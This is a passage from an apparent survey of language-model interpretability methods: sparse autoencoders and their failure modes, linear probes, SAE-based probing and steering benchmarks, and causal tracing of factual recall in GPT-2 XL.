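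In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the autoencoder. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As another control, they fed the trained models a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. A language model then labelled 100 latents per autoencoder and used each label to distinguish real activations from false ones.

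In the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the labels scored noticeably lower for random networks, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers found the same.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its input already has structure. If an activation is a sparse sum $Dz$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which has the same sparse code $z$ but uses the columns of $WD$ as atoms. A text contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, and random layers can pass this sparsity on. A latent that activates on the word "lion" then correctly describes the random network's activations, although the network has learned nothing about lions.

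Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens, to look for a difference that the scores had missed. In trained networks, the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it stayed low, so most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

These controls make it hard to treat a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They do not show that the latents found in trained networks are spurious, because two dictionaries can get the same average for different reasons. Researchers should run the same test on a random baseline and report the difference. Tests that random baselines fail are also useful. For example, Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful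 structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Training again from another start

If the data determine the features, two training runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, once by the similarity of their encoder rows and once by the similarity of their atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

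Two training runs of an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the runs shared only 30%. Two random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so chance accounts for almost none of the matches. But the unmatched latents are hard to dismiss as noise. One was labeled as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label predicted its activity well, yet the most similar latent in the other run responded to fragments of words. Even across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any other.

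The overlap fell with more latents and with more active latents per token, and it rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement on GPT-2 partly because they used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. Choosing a design is awkward because TopK autoencoders recovered known features best in the artificial data but learned less consistent features from real activations.

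Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much data the latents need to stabilize by comparing autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token version, and more data did not consistently improve the labels. But in one BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents closely matched those from the 500-million-token run after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. An analyst who stops training when the usual scores level off may therefore stop long before the latents are reproducible.

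Unstable latents may matter less than one would expect from their number. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found these latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and cluster in small subspaces that do recur between runs. Two runs could then recover the same plane but represent it with different pairs of atoms. In that case, the plane is a better unit of analysis than either pair.

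Agreement between runs can also mislead, because every run minimises the same objective and an error that the objective rewards will recur. For agreement to be useful evidence, the runs also have to start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope autoencoder had the same random seed, which may have inflated the similarity that other researchers reported between layers. The starting weights can matter a great deal. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders, most atoms had barely moved from their random starting directions after 5% of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86.

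### Changing the size and the sparsity

Three faults become visible when an analyst varies the number of latents or how many may be active.

A larger dictionary may split a latent into several more specific ones, which can be an improvement. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that responds to both money and rivers and splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. The split is less useful if the new latents merely detect the word "bank" in any context. An analyst has to read examples for each new latent to tell these cases apart.

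**Absorption**, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, occurs when a specific latent takes over some of the inputs that a general latent should detect. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not respond to "short" because a more specific latent does. Anyone who uses the general latent as a detector will miss these inputs without warning. To find them, an analyst can train a linear probe for the same property and look for inputs where the probe responds, the general latent does not, and another active latent has an atom similar to the probe's direction.

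**Hedging**, named by Chanin and colleagues in 2025, occurs when a dictionary has too few latents and one of them takes on part of a different feature that tends to appear with its own. Suppose every text about a dog activates a "dog" feature at strength 1, and half of these texts also activate a perpendicular "barking" feature at strength 1. The dictionary has room for only one latent, which activates equally on all of these texts. If the latent adds only the dog direction, the squared error is 1 for texts with barking and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.5. If it also adds half of the barking direction, the error is 0.25 for every text. The mixed latent reconstructs better on average, even though it wrongly adds some of the barking direction to texts without barking.

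Absorption and hedging need different remedies. A larger dictionary should reduce hedging if it has room for the missing feature, but it can make absorption worse, because a greater number of specific latents can take over parts of a general one. A single autoencoder can have both faults, so testing only one dictionary size and one sparsity level is rarely enough.

### The case for stable atoms

Splitting and seed instability suggest that a network has no definite set of features and that each autoencoder imposes its own. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that both findings are also compatible with a fixed set of true features if each dictionary finds some of them.

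They start from the assumption that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ atoms, with non-negative weights, from a true dictionary of $M$ atoms. They also assume that no combination of up to $2K$ atoms comes close to cancelling out, and that the inputs are varied enough to include every set of $K$ atoms. They then prove a uniqueness theorem about rival dictionaries that meet the same condition on cancelling and reproduce every activation exactly:

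- A rival with $M$ atoms and the same limit of $K$ active atoms must be the true dictionary.
- No rival of any size can manage with fewer than $K$ active atoms.
- A rival with fewer than $M$ atoms must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

The classical uniqueness theorems fix the dictionary size and the sparsity in advance, whereas this one lets both vary. The canteen example gives some intuition for the last point. Merging fish and chips into a single atom makes the menu one atom shorter, but describing a tray with only fish then takes two atoms, "fish and chips" and "no chips", instead of one.

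Real autoencoders have too few latents and never reconstruct perfectly, so Peng and colleagues add what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the commonest to the rarest. A dictionary with $m$ latents and the right sparsity recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of either dictionary. The sum measures how much activity comes from atoms that the dictionary has no room for. As the dictionary grows, the sum shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. This would explain why dictionaries differ in their rare latents while agreeing on the common ones.

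The guarantee is weak in practice. If the $i$-th most common atom appears with frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows only like $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the latents would only double the number of atoms guaranteed. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations. The principle also covers only dictionaries whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the autoencoders had as many latents as there were features, so the lowest possible error was close to zero. An autoencoder that leaves 29% of the variance unexplained is far from that, so the principle doesn't apply to it. The two results are therefore compatible, but an analyst with a real network can't check whether training has come close enough to the optimum for the principle to apply.

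### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory. Common latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on two different datasets should share the features that are common in both datasets. And large enough dictionaries should contain general features as well as their specific variants.

They tested these on llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Google's gemini-embedding-2, two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, called an embedding. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts.

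About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionary sizes. Matching latents by when they activate instead of by their atoms gave 60% for one model and 66% for the other. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five selections of the data, such as texts from Wikipedia-based datasets and texts from the rest. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms had a match in another dictionary. For principal components fitted to the same selections, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%. However, PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because its components depend on variance and can rotate when the data change slightly. A comparison with autoencoders trained on a random embedding model would better test whether the shared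 atoms come from learning.

These results contradict the view that splitting eventually replaces every feature, but they don't contradict Paulo and Belrose. The small dictionary has 4,096 latents, only 3% as many as the largest. Even if all of them persisted, the other 97% of the largest dictionary's latents could still vary from run to run. Embeddings of whole texts may also be easier to decompose than a language model's activations on single tokens, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

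### Do general features come back?

The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a general feature lost through splitting should return in a still larger dictionary. For example, a family might have three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat", with "pet" active whenever either of the others is. If the dictionary has one latent for the family, that latent responds to all pets. With two latents, the best choice is one for pet-plus-dog and one for pet-plus-cat, so no latent covers all pets. With three, "pet", "dog" and "cat" can each have their own latent.

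Peng and colleagues proved a version of the recovery principle for such families. Their result guarantees that the latents activate on the right inputs, but not that the atoms are right. If "dog" never appears without "pet", one can subtract some of the pet direction from the dog atom and compensate with a larger pet weight, without changing which inputs activate either latent.

They then followed labelled hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. On average, recovery at every level was best in the two largest dictionaries. For texts beginning with "a", the general latent disappeared and came back as predicted. The table shows the share of inputs that activated this latent for each of four two-letter beginnings.

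| Latents | Active per text | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents covered most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each latent's atom included part of the general "a" direction.

As the second column shows, the largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents, which makes the result harder to interpret. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at every size, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, general features may come back because more latents can be active, rather than because the dictionary is larger.

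By contrast, Dorrell's optimality argument rules out a general latent alongside a specific one that adds to it, however large the dictionary. But the argument depends on the L1 penalty, which favours one combined latent over two, whereas Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders. With TopK, using two latents instead of one matters only if the limit on active latents forces something else to be left out. Both theories can therefore be right about their own objectives.

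They also make different assumptions about very large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues' theory excludes a dictionary with one atom for every training item, because many of its atoms would be nearly identical and so violate the condition on cancelling. Ordinary TopK training doesn't enforce that condition, so the theory doesn't rule out that a real autoencoder with far more than 131,072 latents would split general features again.

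To decide between these accounts, researchers would have to vary the number of latents, the number of active latents and the type of penalty separately, on the same activations. If Peng and colleagues are right about TopK, the general latent should keep responding to its whole family in large dictionaries once enough latents can be active. General latents should break up under L1, if Dorrell is right, at every penalty strength that doesn't leave the specific features out altogether. Artificial hierarchies would also help because their correct features are known. In the one Costa and colleagues built, BatchTopK absorbed general features much as L1 did. This counts against the idea that dropping the penalty is enough to keep general features whole, unless BatchTopK allowed too few active latents there as well.

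Even a stable general latent might only be a convenient summary of its specific variants. To test whether a language model uses the general latent, researchers would have to change it while leaving the specific ones alone, then check whether the model's predictions change for the whole family, including members not used to identify the latent.

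## Detecting or steering a concept that can be named in advance

An investigator who already knows which concept matters may only need to collect activations with and without it and find one direction that separates them, rather than learn a dictionary of everything else in the network. In most direct comparisons, this simpler approach has beaten sparse autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering with them, although part of the gap comes from how people pick latents.

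### The linear probe

A linear probe needs activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ with labels $y_i$, equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. Logistic regression, the usual method, turns each activation into a probability,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h_i + b)}},$$

and chooses the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \bigl(y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\bigr),$$

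which is large when the probe is confidently wrong. Most people add a penalty on the length of $w$. Without one, a few hundred examples in a space of several thousand dimensions hardly constrain the answer, because some direction almost always separates them perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The difference of means needs no optimisation at all:

$$w = \text{mean of } h \text{ with the concept} \;-\; \text{mean of } h \text{ without it}.$$

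With either method, the inner product $w^\top h$ scores a new activation, and adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations steers the model.

The two methods can give different directions. Suppose the concept adds $(1, 0)$ to an activation, while text length, which is unrelated to the concept, adds a varying multiple of $(1, 1)$. The direction $(1, -1)$ is an ideal detector because the effect of text length cancels. But $(1, -1)$ is two units of the concept minus one unit of text length, so steering with it changes both. If text length is on average the same with and without the concept, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which is a noisier detector but steers the concept without changing text length.

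Most of the studies below measure detection by AUC, the probability that a method scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A probe can have a high AUC on held-out examples from its own dataset by relying on an accident of how people collected them, so a serious test also uses shifted data, such as text in another language or harmful requests disguised in a new way.

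### What a probe's accuracy is evidence for

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. The probe may even do most of the computation needed to identify the concept, since a flexible enough classifier with enough data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

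| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than twenty points on the random one, which is a good argument for linear probes. Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes the word easier to identify.

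*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for removing ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation, which is little like a real linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control task on a model with random weights and found that accuracy fell substantially, so accuracy on random tags depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it lets one encode the labels, which doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

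None of this shows whether the network uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the output changes. A monitor that reliably flags harmful requests is useful even if the model doesn't use the direction the monitor reads, but someone who wants to steer with the direction, or use it to explain the model's behaviour, needs the causal evidence.

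### Probes on latents against probes on activations

An autoencoder computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information about a concept that isn't already in the activation. They could still help a probe if a few of them match the concept, because a classifier restricted to those few has less opportunity to fit noise. The benefit should be largest when labels are scarce or unreliable.

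*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. The researchers took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they ranked latents by how much their average activity differed between positive and negative examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They fitted the five ordinary classifiers, including logistic regression and a small neural network, to the raw activations.

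Trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score can make autoencoders look better than other methods just because they had more attempts. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation score for each task, then scores that method on separate test data. They tested whether this practitioner does better when SAE probes are among the options.

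With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions, varying the number of examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. They found no meaningful average improvement at any setting, although in some settings the practitioner picked SAE probes on dozens of tasks. They also flipped up to half of the labels. Because this makes validation scores unreliable, they compared one fixed SAE probe with logistic regression, and again found no average benefit.

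On eight tasks with shifted test data, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" reached an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. It was not active at all on the French translation. The label was accurate for English, but the latent was narrower than the concept, and an analyst reading English examples would have had no reason to suspect this.

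The study also explains an earlier result in favour of autoencoders. In 2024 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents in this way, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. After the team added a probe on raw activations that learns how to weight the tokens, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

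Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that, when there are more concepts than dimensions, linear probes should have the same trouble as one-step encoders. Suppose we train a probe to detect the slanted atom, $(0.6, 0.8)$, on items that each contain one of our three atoms. The direction $(1, 1)$ with a threshold of 1.2 works, since it gives the slanted atom 1.4 and the other two 1 each. But a new item with both the east and the north atom scores 2, a false alarm, and no other direction and threshold classify all four items correctly. (Basis pursuit gets this item wrong as well. With more dimensions and less overlap, a sparse-coding solver can succeed where a linear probe fails.)

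They illustrate the scale of the problem with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Under the theoretical formulas, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical model has around 4,000. These formulas omit constant factors and are about recovering all the concepts, so they don't imply that a probe for any particular one will fail. On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues computed codes with a solver and a learned dictionary, and did better than TopK autoencoders on all eight probing datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, theirs was the only unsupervised method to beat a probe on the raw activations. These results make sparse coding worth reconsidering for detection, but they come from a much narrower test than the one with 113 tasks.

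### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that had trained and released many autoencoders, ran a similar comparison on a practical task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose, whether or not the model would refuse it.

They trained on 4,046 prompts, taking harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply, and made some alarming prompts harmless, for instance by asking only for a word count. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making alarming prompts harmless, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

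The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on validation data and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent did not fit even the training data well. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. The team had expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to generalise better than the linear probe. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

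The autoencoders caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. A linear probe trained on their reconstructions scored at most 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on the original kind of data, but 0.048 lower on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues also raise the possibility that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts. In that case even a perfect dictionary would give a sparse probe few useful features, which would still be a disadvantage for anyone who wants to detect harmful intent.

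The autoencoders did help the team check the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the autoencoders with the linear probe. This probably helped the probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates the autoencoders' value.

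Kantamneni and colleagues describe two similar cases in which autoencoder latents revealed a fault in a dataset. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, a latent that responded mostly to full stops reached an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with one. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent's predictions contradicted many labels and were often right. A majority vote of three language models rejected about 25% of the labels in a sample. On these mislabelled sentences the latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate overall. The team later found that ordinary probes could have exposed both faults too. On 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, the probe for ChatGPT texts responded most strongly to punctuation. The CoLA probe's predictions also contradicted many of the wrong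 labels. The autoencoder mainly saves time here, because its latents come with descriptions.

After these results, Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that the probing result alone would not have been enough. They also relied on other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and on the shortage of clear successes after so much work. They speculated that the field had over-invested in the method, but expected it to remain helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour. By December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a wider change in the team's work, from reverse-engineering whole models to problems where they could measure success on current models.

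### Steering with a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on both detection and steering. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, taken from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, the team collected 144 training examples, some written by GPT-4o-mini to include the concept and the rest without it. The detection test also includes hard negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense.

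In the steering test, each method changed the model while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. As in the semi-NMF experiments, the final score is the harmonic mean, so an answer that scores 1 for the concept and 2 on the other points gets 1.5, and one that includes the concept but scores 0 on another point gets 0. The team chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

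| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetunes a small edit to the activations) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA (finetunes small additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
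| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The autoencoders' deficit in detection comes mostly from how their latents are labelled. Choosing the latent that best separates the training examples, rather than relying on published descriptions, raises the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that uses only word counts reaches 0.914, so most of these concepts must be closely tied to particular words, and the test provides little evidence about abstract concepts such as harmful intent.

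The linear probe is among the best detectors but almost useless for steering, possibly because its direction includes parts that cancel unrelated variation, as $(1, -1)$ did in the example above. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, avoids this by training its direction to make the model produce the desired responses as well as to detect the concept. The difference of means steers better than the autoencoders but is not a strong baseline, and in Shafran and colleagues' own comparison, their semi-NMF atoms often matched or beat it.

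Prompting easily outperformed the other methods, and its lead grew with model size. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and nearly 1.1 on the larger. This is the relevant comparison for someone who only wants to change the model's behavior, though it arguably favors prompting because these models were trained to follow instructions. The case for the other methods is that users can sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions, and that a prompt reveals nothing about the model's internals.

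### Choosing latents by what they do

Analysts usually name a latent after the text that activates it, but for steering they need to know what it does to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows how much the two can differ. One latent in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it slightly had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Amplifying another latent, whose atom promotes the word "hair", made the model write coherent sentences about hair.

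To find the useful ones, they multiply each atom by the model's output matrix and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. Then they amplify the latent on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and compute roughly

$$S_{\text{out}} = \Bigl(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Bigr)\,p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the listed token that now ranks highest, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. Latents with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers, and few of them also responded to the tokens they promote.

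Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average rose from the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had reported to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. These gains bring the autoencoders near LoRA and ReFT-r1, but filtering accounts for only part of them. Without the filter, the rerun gave 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. About three quarters of the gain at layer 31 therefore did not come from the choice of latents. The filter also removes concepts from the test, so a high average doesn't help a user who needs one of those concepts, and the scores for the other methods still cover all 500.

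Researchers at Anthropic have tried to predict a latent's effect from the latents it influences in later layers. *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents of a cross-layer transcoder that both respond to the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. When the model is asked about the colour of grass, suppressing the first changes its answer to "red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The two latents have different downstream connections. The second feeds into latents involved in writing colour codes for web pages, and suppressing it changes the answer when the question is about green's colour code.

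The team then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the right latent ranked at 0.457 on average when Claude was given only the text that activates each latent. Adding the promoted tokens and the downstream connections improved this to 0.355. With four candidates, a score of 0.355 is an average position of about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and it mostly shows that the standard descriptions give little information about steering.

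The strongest retest so far of steering with latents uses labelled data to pick them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They used each latent as a detector, counting a post as positive if the latent was active on a large enough share of its tokens. They then matched latents to the tags they predicted best and kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their published labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had found.

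The LoRA score comes from a different list of concepts, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the topics for which they had found a well-matched latent, and prompting also scored higher on these simpler topics. They do show that an autoencoder can contain directions that steer well and that published labels often fail to identify them. Unlike Arad and colleagues, they found that filtering by output score helped only a little, perhaps because a latent that tracks a topic across a whole post is already likely to influence what the model writes about.

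Other recent work also relies on labels. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) lists many methods that select and weight latents by comparing examples with and without a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice. Latents whose atoms resemble a probe's direction steer about as well, which suggests that the autoencoder has split the concept among several latents. These methods may well improve steering, but they need labelled examples, and autoencoders were originally attractive because they did not. The difference of means and ReFT-r1 can use the same examples, so any comparison should include them.

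### What to try first

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's team published in December 2025, recommends trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only after they fail. Comparisons between methods support this advice for any concept that can be named in advance.

With a hundred or more labelled examples, the first step is to fit a logistic regression and a difference of means, and test both on data from a different source. The next is to run the probe on a large body of unrelated text and read what activates it most, which is how Kantamneni and colleagues found that a probe was relying on full stops. If an autoencoder for the model already exists, its labelled latents are a quick second check for the same kind of fault. For steering, a probe's direction is a poor default even if it detects the concept well. The first thing to try is a prompt, and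 if that isn't reliable enough, the next options are finetuning or training a direction on the model's output, as ReFT-r1 does.

In theory, autoencoders should be more useful when there are only a few examples, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage on average even then. One exception they cite is work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which switching off latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data were scarce. Usually, though, it makes more sense to get more examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote examples for *AxBench* at a cost of less than a cent for 144. Researchers can then compare a latent with the ordinary probe on validation data. It is best to save the real examples for the final test, because generated text may express the concept more obviously than real text does.

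A language model can judge texts directly, without labelled examples. In *AxBench*, this reached an AUC of 0.929, against 0.695 for an autoencoder latent chosen by its published label. It takes more compute per text than a probe, so for continuous monitoring one can train a probe on the model's judgements. Searching an autoencoder's published labels is still a reasonable way to find candidate latents. Before relying on one, it helps to test it on a few texts that express the concept in other words or another language and, for steering, to amplify it and read what the model writes.

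## Locating a computation with causal tracing

Researchers use causal tracing to look for the layer that supplied a model's answer, such as "Seattle", by intervening on the activations while the model runs. A probe can show that the activations contain the answer, and steering can make the model write it, but neither method identifies the layer that supplied it.

### The three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the method to study how language models recall facts. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". The investigator runs the model in three ways:

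1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the investigator saves the activation at every token and layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** The investigator adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but the investigator overwrites one activation with its clean value and lets the later layers continue from there. This run is repeated for each token and layer.

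Two differences in the probability $p$ of the right answer summarise the results:

$$\text{total effect} = p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.55 after restoring the activation at "Needle" in layer 15. The total effect is 0.80 and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.45, so restoring it recovers 56% of the lost probability. Indirect effects need not add up to the total effect, so the other 44% is not necessarily due to other activations. If the same information passes through layer 14 and then layer 15, restoring the activation at either layer might recover 0.45.

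### Facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations at the last token of the prompt in the final layers had a large effect, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. The new finding was a second site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

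A further experiment tested the role of the MLPs by restoring an activation at the subject's last token while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. The essential MLP computation therefore seemed to lie in the layers between them. Holding the attention modules to their corrupted outputs made no comparable difference.

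"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle-layer MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. The paper tests this idea with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP. For example, ROME can make a model complete prompts as if the Space Needle were in Paris. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

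### How the investigator damages the input

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the results depend heavily on how the input is corrupted. Activation patching is the general name for overwriting activations with values from another run. Instead of adding noise, they replaced the subject with a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". On 145 such pairs in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLPs, around layer 16, was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, where it hardly stood out.

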